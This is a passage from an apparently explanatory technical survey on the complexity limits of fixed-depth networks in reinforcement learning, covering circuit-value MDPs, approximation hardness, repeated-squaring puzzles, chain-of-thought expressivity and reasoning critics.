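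Two features of the environment make the best action easy to compute. First, the environment stores a result after each action, and the next forward pass can read it, so a network with d layers has applied nd layers in sequence by the time the list is complete. Second, the agent doesn't need to predict the circuit's output to act optimally, because if the output is 0, no policy earns any reward and working through the nodes is as good as any other behaviour.

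The value function becomes easier to compute as the episode goes on. Feng and Zhong remark that only the early steps can be hard, because at the last step Q is just the immediate reward. A simple count, which is not in their paper, shows how many of the last steps are easy. If j nodes are unknown, a constant-depth circuit can test all 2^j combinations of their values in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with every gate. This takes polynomially many gates if j is at most c log₂ n for some constant c. With about a thousand nodes and c = 1, the value is easy to compute for the last ten steps, when there are at most 1,024 combinations to test. The same method works for the last ten variables in the 3-SAT MDP, where it also finds the best action.

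Many training methods pair a policy with a critic, a network that estimates values. In the circuit-value MDP, if TC0 ≠ P, a fixed-depth critic must give wrong estimates for some circuits, even if it shares all its layers with an optimal policy. This limit does not apply to a critic that can generate intermediate reasoning steps before its estimate. Poor value estimates are therefore weak evidence that a policy has reached its depth limit.

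An agent that chooses actions by their estimated values doesn't need exact estimates, as long as the best action gets the highest one. In this environment, a function that gives 1 to the lowest-numbered available node and 0 to all others is wrong about most values, but an agent using it always chooses an optimal action.

### Early choices that cannot be undone

A small change to the circuit-value MDP makes the best action hard to compute. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of ½ before naming a node, but not after. Taking it is optimal exactly when the circuit outputs 0, so choosing the first action is now P-complete. As in the circuit-guessing environment of the previous section, the only obstacle is a lack of serial computation.

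If the agent can instead take the ½ at any time, including after the list is complete, the best action is easy to compute again. The agent fills in the list, reads the output and takes the ½ if the output is 0. Both versions use the same circuit, which takes the same work to evaluate, and they differ only in the deadline for the decision.

| Environment | Rules | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
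| Majority MDP | AC0 | AC0 | In TC0, outside AC0 |
| 3-SAT MDP | AC0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit-value MDP | AC0 | AC0 | P-complete |
| The same, with a sure ½ at the start only | AC0 | P-complete | P-complete |
| The same, with a sure ½ at any time | AC0 | AC0 | P-complete |

To find out whether a depth limit applies to a policy, one should look for irreversible choices that the agent must make early and whose value depends on a long chain of consequences. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so the player has to judge the push beforehand. Walking around the boxes is usually reversible, but it changes only the player's position, so the network can store little information that way.

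If every action in the last version of the circuit-value MDP reduced the total reward by 0.0001, evaluating a circuit of a thousand nodes would reduce it by 0.1. An exactly optimal agent would again have to decide at the start, but an agent that evaluated the circuit first would fall short of the optimal total by at most 0.1.

The rules are not always the simplest of the three functions. Feng and Zhong give the example of an environment with complicated transitions and no rewards, where every policy is optimal and every value is 0. They regard such cases as pathological, but milder ones are common. For example, a robot may see the weather through a window while it works, which makes predicting its next image much harder than doing its job.

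### Experiments on simulated robots

Both papers also tested how well small networks can approximate these functions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make jointed bodies run or balance a pole. The optimal policies and values are unknown there, so the experimenters first trained an agent with a standard algorithm and substituted what it had learned. They then trained small feedforward networks to reproduce each function on states the agent had visited.

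| | Zhu and colleagues | Feng and Zhong |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum, Walker2d | Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum |
| Algorithm that trained the agent | Soft Actor-Critic | TD3 |
| Functions | Transitions, rewards, Q | Transitions, rewards, policy, Q |
| Small networks | 1 to 3 hidden layers, 16 to 128 units wide | 2 or 3 layers, 16 or 32 units wide |
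| Error measure | Mean squared error divided by the mean square of the target | Root mean squared error divided by the target's standard deviation |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 5 |
| Order of errors | Q above transitions and rewards | Q above policy, policy above transitions and rewards |

Both papers present the errors only in graphs, and report the same order of errors in every environment and for every network size. The two error scales are not comparable. If Q averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a network that always outputs 100 has an error of about 0.01 on Zhu and colleagues' scale and 1 on Feng and Zhong's.

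Zhu and colleagues worried that their algorithm's Q estimates might be biased, so they repeated the comparison with values learned by another algorithm and with averages of three sampled returns per state. Q remained the hardest function to fit.

These results agree with the theorems but do not test them. The theorems concern exact answers as inputs grow, whereas each simulated body has a fixed size and the experiments measured average errors on the states that one agent visited. In Feng and Zhong's experiments, networks with 3 layers of 256 units also produced both the target policy and the target Q function, so constant-depth networks can compute both. A smaller network's failure to copy them suggests that it was too narrow or difficult to train.

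The low errors for transitions may also have a simpler explanation. One simulated step covers a small fraction of a second, so a network that copied the current state would often come close to the next one. Q, which adds up rewards over many steps, has no similar shortcut.

The order of the errors does not predict which kind of network will play better. In the chess tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's value network alone had a higher rating than its policy network alone.

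Neither paper trained networks on the environments it constructed. The circuit-value MDP would allow a direct test. The theory predicts that as the circuits get deeper, a fixed-depth network can keep choosing the right node while its estimates of the starting value get worse.

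## Working out how much reward must be lost

A one-pass policy that misses the best action may still earn nearly all the available reward. In the coin-flipping MDP built from a circuit, a wrong first choice can reduce the reward by as little as 2^(−(k+1)), where k is the number of AND levels. Judging whether a depth limit matters therefore requires knowing how much reward a policy must lose and on how many instances. The answer depends heavily on the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still count.

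### Near-optimal planning with a constant discount

For environments written out as a table, value iteration gives an upper bound on the loss. The elementary calculation below combines standard bounds and is not a published theorem about networks.

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. No value can then exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so if value iteration starts with all values at zero, its largest error is at most 1/(1 − γ). Each round of value iteration, also called a Bellman update, shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ or better, a pattern that Rawat describes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) as a geometric rate of convergence. After k updates, the error is at most

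γ^k/(1 − γ)

A policy can choose good actions without exact values. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the action with the best estimate is at most 2γε worse than the best action. Over all future steps, this loss adds up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ), a bound due to Satinder Singh and Richard Yee.

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Updates for a value error of 0.1 | Updates for a total loss of 0.1 |
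|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 1,214 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,206 | 16,802 |

Each update is in TC0, because it only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. If the discount and the permitted loss are constant, the number of updates is also constant, so near-optimal planning from a table is in TC0. Exactly optimal planning, however, is P-complete.

The difference comes entirely from choices between actions with nearly equal values. At γ = 0.9, halving the error takes about 6.6 updates, so reducing it to 1/n takes a number of updates proportional to log n. This keeps the problem in NC. If the best action's value always exceeded the others by at least 1/n^c for some constant c, finding that action would also be in NC. Unless NC = P, the hard instances must have gaps smaller than 1/n^c, as in the coin-flipping MDP.

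The bound can also be pessimistic. In the two-state example from the background section, it guarantees the right action only after 15 updates, but two are enough.

Membership in TC0 does not mean that a real network has enough layers. A network that performed one update per layer would need 1,214 layers to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99, but the Leela network that Lin and colleagues tested has fifteen. Learned updates are also inexact. *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) bounds the loss after N approximate iterations by Cδ/(1 − γ)² + γ^N V_max, where δ measures the approximation error, C is a constant and V_max is the highest possible value. More iterations shrink only the second term, and at γ = 0.99 the first term is 10,000 Cδ.

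The result partly extends to environments described by rules. If the rules are deterministic and computable in TC0, and there are at most polynomially many actions, a circuit can try every sequence of k actions in parallel. For constant k, the number of sequences is polynomial and the circuit has constant depth. But ten actions and 72 steps give 10^72 sequences, so the result applies to complexity classes and does not provide a practical method.

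### Horizons that grow with the problem

A constant discount factor works poorly for some tasks. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for winning a game after 1,000 moves is worth about 0.00004 at the start, so an agent could ignore the win and still count as near-optimal. For the win to matter, γ must approach 1 as games get longer, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must grow roughly in proportion to their length. The number of updates then grows at least as fast, so the constant-depth argument fails.

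There is evidence that exact planning cannot be done much faster. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) reports a result by Anne Condon on finite-horizon MDPs in which the number of steps T grows in proportion to the number of states m. She showed that parallel planning takes about n^(1/3) time, where n is the length of the input, and that any polynomial improvement would give every problem in P a polynomial speed-up. A table listing a probability for every pair of states at each of T steps has about m³ entries, so n^(1/3) is about T. Parallel planning therefore takes roughly one round per step of the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors.

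A long enough horizon can also turn a tiny gap into a large loss. Suppose the coin-flipping MDP is changed so that an agent that reaches an input bit of 1 returns to the output gate, and an agent that reaches a 0 is trapped forever. Each step gives a reward of 1 outside the trap and 0 inside it. At the start, the agent can instead decline to enter and receive ½ per step forever.

If the circuit outputs 1, a good agent never reaches the trap and earns an average reward of 1 per step. If the circuit outputs 0, every round leads to the trap with probability at least 2^(−k), so the agent is certain to fall in eventually and its long-run average reward is 0. A wrong first choice therefore lowers the average reward by at least ½. If a fixed-depth network's average reward were always less than ½ below the best possible, TC0 would equal P.

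This loss appears only over very long periods. With three AND levels, the agent survives at most eight rounds on average, but with a hundred it might survive 10^30 rounds. In the discounted version, γ must be close enough to 1 that rewards still count after that many rounds. The construction does not settle whether a constant-depth policy can be nearly optimal in a written-out environment whose horizon is only polynomial. For compactly described environments, a polynomial horizon is enough to force a large loss.

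### The depth of the deepest 1

Liu and colleagues prove such a result in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (ICLR 2026). They use alternating circuits, which are made of AND and OR gates, with each kind feeding only the other. The depth of a gate is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The depth-of-1 problem is to find the greatest depth at which any gate outputs 1.

The following circuit has inputs x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, with both settings of x4.

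| Gate | Depth | Output if x4 = 0 | Output if x4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 = x1 OR x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g2 = x2 OR x4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| g3 = x3 OR x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g4 = g1 AND g3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| g5 = g2 AND g3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| g6 = g4 OR g5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| g7 = g2 AND g6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| g8 = g5 OR g7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The deepest 1 is at depth 3 if x4 = 0 and at depth 5 if x4 = 1.

Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even a rough estimate of this depth is P-hard to compute. Greenlaw and colleagues outline the idea, which is to extend the circuit so that its output greatly affects the depth. Suppose we attach a chain of 81 alternating gates to g8, each of which passes on the value it receives. If g8 outputs 0, so does every gate in the chain, and the deepest 1 is among the original eight gates, at a depth of at most 8. If g8 outputs 1, the deepest 1 is at depth 5 + 81 = 86.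 An estimate between a tenth of the true depth and the true depth is then at most 8 if g8 outputs 0 and at least 8.6 if it outputs 1, so we can use it to work out g8's output. The same argument works for less accurate estimates if we use a longer chain.

### A forced choice between a circuit and a chain

Liu and colleagues turn this problem into a deterministic environment. The agent sees an alternating circuit with its input bits and a separate chain of k alternating gates, all of which output 1. Its first action selects a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the environment removes the other. The agent can then select one more gate per step and has enough steps to select them all. Its reward at the end is the depth of the deepest gate it selected, or zero if any selected gate outputs 0.

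The best possible reward is k or the depth d of the circuit's deepest 1, whichever is larger. With the example circuit and a chain of four gates, the agent should take the chain if x4 = 0, earning 4 instead of 3, and the circuit if x4 = 1, earning 5 instead of 4.

The agent's choices between a circuit and chains of different lengths give an estimate of d. Given chains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gates, a perfect agent chooses the example circuit over the chains of 1 and 2 gates if x4 = 0, and also over the chain of 4 gates if x4 = 1. It chooses the longer chains over the circuit.

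An imperfect agent gives a looser estimate. Suppose that a policy always earns at least a fraction ε of the best reward, and that it takes the circuit against a chain of length L but takes the chain when its length is 2L. The circuit can pay at most d, so taking it against length L implies d ≥ εL. The chain of length 2L pays 2L, so taking it implies 2L ≥ εd. Together,

εL ≤ d ≤ 2L/ε

If ε = ½ and L = 4, for example, d lies between 2 and 16. We can also bound d when the policy never switches. If the policy takes the circuit even over a chain as long as the circuit's total number of gates, d is at least ε times that number. If it takes even a single-gate chain over the circuit, d is at most 1/ε.

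For a circuit with a thousand gates, chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 gates give eleven comparisons, which can all run in parallel. A fast parallel policy with such a guarantee would therefore give a fast parallel estimate of d, and NC would equal P. Liu and colleagues conclude that if NC ≠ P, then for any chosen fraction, every parallel policy earns less than that fraction of the optimum on some instance. The same holds for an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, if a parallel algorithm computes the estimates. With minor changes to the construction, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

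A shorter argument, which is not in their paper, needs only one comparison. It attaches a chain of 811 gates to g8 and offers a separate chain of 81 gates as the alternative. If g8 outputs 0, the circuit yields a reward of at most 8, which is less than a tenth of 81, so a policy that earns at least a tenth of the optimum must take the separate chain. If g8 outputs 1, the circuit yields 816, and 81 is less than a tenth of that, so the policy must take the circuit. Its first action therefore reveals the output of g8. Constant-depth circuits can set up this comparison, so for fixed-depth networks the conclusion follows from TC0 ≠ P alone.

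### Why fast planning in deterministic environments is still possible

Solving a deterministic MDP is in NC when the MDP is written out as a table. This environment is deterministic, but the result doesn't apply here because the network receives only the circuit and the chain, which take a few lines to describe. A table would have to list every state, and each state is a set of selected gates. The eight gates of the example have 2^8 = 256 subsets, and a hundred gates have about 10^30.

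If written out, the table for a circuit of n gates would have length at least 2^n. An algorithm whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the input length would then have about n rounds, enough to evaluate the gates one after another.

### What a coin flip can earn

The theorem concerns policies that always take the same action in the same state. A policy that can choose at random can do much better in this environment, because only the choice between circuit and chain is hard.

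After taking the circuit, the agent can keep selecting gates it can already verify. An OR gate is safe to select if at least one of its inputs is an input bit of 1 or a selected gate, and an AND gate is safe if both inputs are. Checking this takes constant depth, and the environment records the selected gates, as in the circuit-value MDP of Feng and Zhong. The agent eventually selects every gate that outputs 1 and earns exactly d. If it takes the chain instead, it earns k by selecting only the chain's last gate.

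An agent that chooses between the two by flipping a fair coin therefore earns (d + k)/2 on average, which is at least half the optimum on every instance. The agent has to exclude circuits with no 1, which it can do by checking only the gates next to the inputs.

No fixed-depth policy can guarantee much more than half the optimal reward unless non-uniform TC0 contains P. In the comparison with 81 and 811 gates, a randomised policy that guaranteed 60 per cent would have to choose the circuit with probability above 0.55 when g8 outputs 1 and below 0.45 when it outputs 0. A majority vote over many runs would then compute the circuit's output. The unavoidable expected loss in this environment is therefore about half the optimum. To increase that loss, a designer has to offer more than two options or, as in the environments of Allender and colleagues, require a long series of correct replies.

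### Losses in other problems

P-completeness alone does not determine how much a parallel algorithm must lose, because P-complete problems differ widely in how well they can be approximated. Greenlaw and colleagues collect examples. In bin packing, where the goal is to fit items into as few containers as possible, parallel algorithms can come within any fixed percentage of the optimum. In the high-degree subgraph problem, where the goal is to find a part of a graph in which every point has many neighbours, they can guarantee any fraction of the optimum below one half, but a guarantee of one half or better would imply NC = P.

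Some problems also do not allow even a very loose estimate. One procedure goes through the points of a graph in order and keeps each point that has no neighbour among those already kept. Greenlaw and colleagues prove that, unless NC = P, no NC algorithm can estimate how many points the procedure keeps, even to within a fixed power of the true number. Their proof adds a large group of points that the procedure keeps only if it rejects one particular point. This magnifies the effect of that one decision on the count, much as the attached chain magnifies the output of g8.

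Liu and colleagues conjecture that inherently serial decisions are fairly common in reinforcement learning, and they point to other problems that are P-complete to approximate, such as linear programming. But P-complete problems differ in how easily they can be approximated, so each decision problem needs its own argument.

### Ways round the theorem

Liu and colleagues list four ways around their result. A proof that NC = P would make its assumption false, though they consider this unlikely.

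Another way is to use a slow, serial learning algorithm that discovers a good policy and then compresses it into a fast one. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only uniform circuits. This approach is promising when the environment is fixed or the same few circuits recur, but it is unlikely to help when every episode has a new circuit, because a compressed constant-depth policy that always chose correctly would put P in non-uniform TC0.

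A designer can also give the policy or value function more serial computation, for instance by letting the agent simulate the environment before it acts. This removes the limit completely in both the forced-choice and circuit-guessing environments.

The remaining option is to accept very bad worst-case results, provided they are rare. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel algorithm may handle most instances that occur in practice. The expected loss is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the average reward lost when the choice is wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of the circuits in a circuit-guessing environment are too deep for a network, so it guesses on those and is wrong half the time. If each wrong guess loses 1 unit of reward, the network loses an average of 0.005 per episode, which few experiments would detect. The worst-case theorems allow the share of hard circuits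 to be even smaller.

### Hardness on sampled instances

To show that a policy must lose reward on average, we need a problem that is hard on randomly drawn instances. The best-known candidate comes from cryptography. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed it in 1996 for time-lock puzzles, which are meant to take a set amount of time to solve however many computers work on them. One multiplies two large secret primes to get a modulus N, picks a number x, and asks for the result of squaring x repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time:

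y = x^(2^t) mod N

With N = 77, squaring 2 repeatedly modulo N gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4 after five steps. For example, 16² = 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77.

A single squaring modulo N is in TC0. The conjecture is that for large random N, anyone who lacks the prime factors has at most a negligible chance of computing t successive squarings much faster than by doing them one at a time, even with polynomially many processors. This implies NC ≠ P, since t squarings take polynomial time when t is polynomial, but the conjecture could fail even if NC ≠ P. It is therefore a stronger assumption than those behind the worst-case results.

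The small example has a shortcut because, from 4 onward, the sequence repeats every four squarings. The result after 100 squarings is therefore the same as after four, which is 9. For large random moduli, such cycles are usually far too long to help. Knowing the factors gives another shortcut. Since 77 = 7 × 11, we can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. For a 2,048-bit modulus, this cuts a million squarings to about two thousand, plus some multiplications.

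For a given modulus, the hard inputs cannot be rare, because a circuit that works for most inputs can be made to work for all of them. Suppose a circuit performs the five squarings modulo 77 correctly for 90 per cent of starting numbers, and we want the result for 2. We multiply 2 by a random number such as 3, for which we have computed the result, 9, in advance. The circuit receives 6 and returns 36, and dividing by 9 gives 4. The product is equally likely to be any number that has no factor in common with 77, so the circuit is right about 90 per cent of the time whatever the starting number. Taking a vote over many multipliers, stored with their results in a table prepared once for each modulus, makes the answer reliable for every input.

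### An environment with one choice

These facts let us build a simple environment in which guessing loses reward on average. Each episode draws a new N and x, and a random string r with as many bits as N. The agent sees N, x, r and a number t, which is polynomial in the length of N but much larger than that length. It makes one choice, 0 or 1, to predict whether y has an even or odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. The environment then squares x t times, once per step, and gives an undiscounted reward of 1 if the prediction was right.

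With N = 77, x = 2 and t = 5, the result is y = 4, or 0000100 in seven bits. If r is 1010110, it has a 1 in the only position where y does, so the right choice is 1.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who can predict this kind of parity noticeably better than chance can recover y itself with noticeable probability. Their method combines predictions for many different strings, which takes little depth. If the squaring conjecture holds, a fixed-depth policy therefore earns ½ per episode, up to a negligible amount, while the best policy earns 1. The expected loss from guessing is ½ on ordinary sampled episodes, not only on some unknown worst case.

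Requiring several predictions at once increases the loss. If the agent has to name ten such parities in a single action, each of an independent random string, a guess is right with probability 1/1,024, so the best one-pass policy loses about 99.9 per cent of the reward.

The modulus N has to change from episode to episode. If it stayed the same, training could store its factors in the weights, and a policy could use the shortcut through the exponent. If x also stayed the same, the weights could hold y. With a new modulus each time, the policy has to do the squarings. An agent that can perform t squarings in sequence before it answers earns the full reward in every episode.

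## Adding computation by written reasoning

An agent can carry out a long series of dependent steps before acting if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Language models do this with a chain of thought, a run of tokens written between the question and the answer. The model generates each token in one forward pass and adds it to the input for the next.

Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 1 can never use a result from layer 5. When the model writes a token, the last layer's output determines the token, which then enters the first layer at the next position. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest chain of computation can therefore grow from L layers to about (T + 1)L. A fifteen-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can apply about 15,000 layers in sequence. However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries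 fewer than 17 bits, so a long intermediate result takes several tokens.

### One gate per token

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network of fixed depth can evaluate a circuit of any depth by writing the value of one gate per token, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. Each position encoding (a vector that marks a token's place in the sequence) stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feedforward stage combines them.

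The table shows this for the five-gate circuit from the background section, with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 in positions 1 to 3.

| Position | Token there | Next gate, from the position encoding | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x3 = 1 | g1: AND of positions 1 and 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | g1 = 0 | g2: OR of positions 2 and 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | g2 = 1 | g3: NOT of position 4 | 0 | 1 |
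| 6 | g3 = 1 | g4: AND of positions 5 and 6 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 7 | g4 = 1 | g5: AND of positions 7 and 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The network writes down the value of one gate at a time, so written reasoning takes five steps, one more than parallel evaluation. Each gate takes the same few layers to compute, because the values already written are ordinary inputs to the next pass. The last token is the circuit's output.

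For written reasoning to help, its tokens have to carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues use this to explain why a language model in an earlier experiment did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning than when it answered directly.

### Number of tokens and computing power

Li and colleagues proved that transformers with a constant number of layers, constant precision and vectors of length O(log n) can compute any function that a family of circuits with T(n) gates computes, where T is a polynomial. The number of tokens they need is proportional to T(n). The position encodings contain the circuit, so each input length has its own network. With polynomially many tokens, these networks solve exactly the problems in P/poly. Without written reasoning, constant-precision transformers stay within AC0, which is known to be smaller than P/poly, so written reasoning provably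 lets them solve more problems. For log-precision transformers, the same conclusion depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P/poly.

Li and colleagues prove that if the vectors may have polynomial length and the numbers O(log n) bits, T tokens have the power of a circuit with T + 1 gates, each of which may compute any function in TC0.

Writing a logarithmic number of tokens adds almost no computational power to a fixed-depth network. Suppose a network writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1. There are 1,024 possible texts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel, keeping the one in which each token is what the network would write after the preceding tokens. For c log n tokens, where n is the input length, the number of texts is polynomial in n, so the circuit still has polynomial size and constant depth.

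Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, study a single network for all input lengths. Its precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of input and written tokens. Their constructions also assume averaging hard attention, a mask that hides each token from itself, and "projected pre-norm", which lets a layer normalize a chosen part of a vector instead of all of it. Their upper bounds do not need these additional assumptions.

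They first show that writing about n tokens is enough for a transformer to recognize any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. In the cup game, the network would write the arrangement after each shuffle. At each step, it reads the current arrangement from the newest token, uses attention to fetch the next shuffle, and looks up the result in the feedforward stage. By contrast, a one-pass transformer cannot track five cups for every n unless TC0 = NC1.

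The difficult part of the construction is fetching the right shuffle. Averaging over i tokens turns a count of 3 into 3/i, so the same count has different values at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal turn a pair of numbers (x, y) into the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and scale it to length 1. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) then give the same vector. The dot product of the vectors for two counts is 1 if the counts are equal and smaller otherwise, so attention can pick out the match. Large counts require high precision. The dot product is about 0.990 for the counts 3 and 2, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10^(−13) below 1, so it rounds to 1 in 16-bit arithmetic.

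The same device can simulate a Turing machine at one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and how its heads moved. To read a square of the tape, the network adds up the head's past moves to find its position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then.

In the other direction, about (n + t)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for an ordinary program to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t, because each token attends to at most n + t others. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

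| Written tokens | What the network can compute | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| O(log n) | Only problems in AC0 | Constant precision |
| O(log n) | Only problems in TC0 | O(log n) bits |
| About n | All regular languages and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time | One network for all n, O(log n) bits, with the attention and normalization that Merrill and Sabharwal assume |
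| About n² | Includes deciding whether a route joins two points in a town of one-way streets | As above |
| Polynomially many | Exactly P | As above |
| Polynomially many | Exactly P/poly | A separate network for each n, constant precision |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can compute | O(log n) bits, softmax attention |

The last row is a 2026 result that Kolaitis and Sengupta include in their survey.

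Planning in an MDP written out as a table is P-complete, so a one-pass transformer cannot always do it unless TC0 = P, but a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can. The usual method is dynamic programming, which computes and stores partial results, each based on earlier ones. Yehudai and colleagues credit Guhao Feng and others with showing in 2023 that written reasoning lets transformers do dynamic programming. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes the same result as covering problems that bounded-depth transformers cannot solve.

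### Experiments on four tasks

Li and colleagues trained transformers with different numbers of layers on four tasks. All the models had vectors of length 512 and eight attention heads, and trained for a million steps with 64 new examples per step. One group learned to answer directly, and another to write a chain that the experimenters had designed before answering. Written chains also supply more training labels, which could help for reasons unrelated to depth. To control for this, a third group learned to predict the chain's entries at the input positions but still had to answer in one pass.

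| Task | Written chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | Running total | Shallow one-pass networks trained on the running totals do well at moderate lengths; writing is much better on long inputs |
| Combining shuffles of five objects | Result after each shuffle | Direct answers mostly stay at about 20 per cent, which is chance; only writing solves the task well |
| Squaring repeatedly modulo a prime below 1,000 | Result after each squaring | Hard to learn without writing; one layer is enough to express the solution with it |
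| Evaluating a random circuit | Type, input values and output of each gate | Writing beats both one-pass groups, most clearly at low depth |

For the writing group, Li and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the network predicted every token of the chain correctly. This could understate the group's accuracy, because a network can make a mistake in the chain and still reach the right answer.

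The comparison with the third group shows that extra labels do not explain the whole advantage of writing. However, two of the one-pass failures are weaker evidence of a depth limit than they appear. In the squaring task, there are only 168 primes below 1,000, so for each number of squarings a table of at most about 168,000 entries holds every answer, and constant-depth circuits can store that table. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions of the hardness conjecture, which requires a large modulus with unknown factors. In the shuffling task, chance accuracy is partly a failure of training, since Liu, Ash and colleagues had trained transformers with at most 16 layers to exceed 99 per cent accuracy on sequences of 100 shuffles without written reasoning.

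### How many tokens particular problems need

The theorems show how many tokens are enough, but proving that a problem needs a certain number is harder. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) does this for transformers with unique hard attention. Parity, multiplication and finding a median each need a number of tokens at least proportional to n. Deciding whether a path exists in a directed graph without cycles needs a number at least proportional to |E| log |V|, for |E| edges and |V| vertices. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of all these bounds.

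The bounds depend on the type of attention. A network whose attention can average needs no written tokens to compute parity, since one layer can count the 1s, as in the light-switch example.

Nobody is likely to prove much larger bounds soon. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine at one token per step, so a proof that some problem needs n² tokens would also prove that no Turing machine solves it in fewer than about n² steps. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, such proofs have been extremely difficult to find even for NP-complete problems.

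The number of tokens needed also depends on the format of the reasoning. Yehudai and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can answer any of their tree-shaped questions with n tokens by writing one sub-answer at a time, from the bottom of the tree upwards. In the construction for arithmetic by Feng and others, the network rewrites the whole expression after each partial result, which takes n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … tokens. For 1,000 symbols, that is about 500,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the bottom-up method. Part of the saving arises because Yehudai and colleagues mark each input token's place in the tree in advance. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a logarithmic number of tokens is too few for these questions. At logarithmic precision, it is an open problem whether a number between log n and n would be enough.

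### The cost of planning in writing

A balanced tree with a million nodes has about 20 levels. A transformer with about 20 layers can evaluate it in one pass, whereas the two-layer transformer has to write a million tokens. The number of tokens needed grows with the total amount of work, while the number of layers needed grows only with the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

Value iteration has the same shape. Take an MDP with 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 50 steps. The full calculation has

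100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 action values

Each action value is a sum over up to 100 possible next states, so 50 updates of 400 action values can require 2,000,000 multiplications and additions. The longest chain of dependent steps is only 50 updates, because the action values in one update depend only on the values from the previous update.

A network that writes each action value as one token needs 20,000 tokens, which takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Values with several digits may take several tokens each. If the network computes all four action values for a state in one pass and writes only the largest, it needs 5,000 tokens and 50 seconds. If it has to write out every multiplication, it needs about two million tokens and more than five hours. A network that repeated its layers could update all the states together and would need only 50 rounds.

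Writing is much less wasteful when the circuit is one long chain, because little of the work can be done in parallel. The intermediate results can still be very long, however. In the squaring environment with a 2,048-bit modulus, each result has up to 617 decimal digits, so a million squarings would produce about 600 million digits.

### Critics that reason before estimating a value

Value functions can be P-complete even when the best action is easy to compute, so it makes sense for critics to reason in writing. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, used such critics to train language models on mathematics. The state is a problem with a partial solution, and its value is the probability that the current model, called the actor, will finish correctly under its own policy, which may not be the best one.

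A standard critic outputs a number after one pass. The generative critic of Shan and colleagues first writes an analysis, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and average success rate. The critic learned first from sample analyses by GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where v is its estimate and r is 1 if the actor's solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

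To compare the two types, Shan and colleagues kept the actor fixed and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The one-pass critics' errors barely changed with size and varied widely between seeds. The generative critics had lower errors at every size, improved steadily as size increased, and varied much less between seeds.

| Test | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
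|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 2 continuations | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picks the best of 4 | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Picks the best of 8 | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Squared error, problems like those in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 |
| Squared error, easier problems (MATH 500) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 |
| Squared error, harder problems (AIME 2024) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 |
| Squared error, science questions (GPQA) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 |

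Better estimates improved the actor slightly. The actor trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 per cent with a one-pass critic and 50.2 and 49.9 per cent with two methods that use no critic. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and on two others a method without a critic did slightly better. Each training iteration required about 2.1 times the resources of one with a standard critic.

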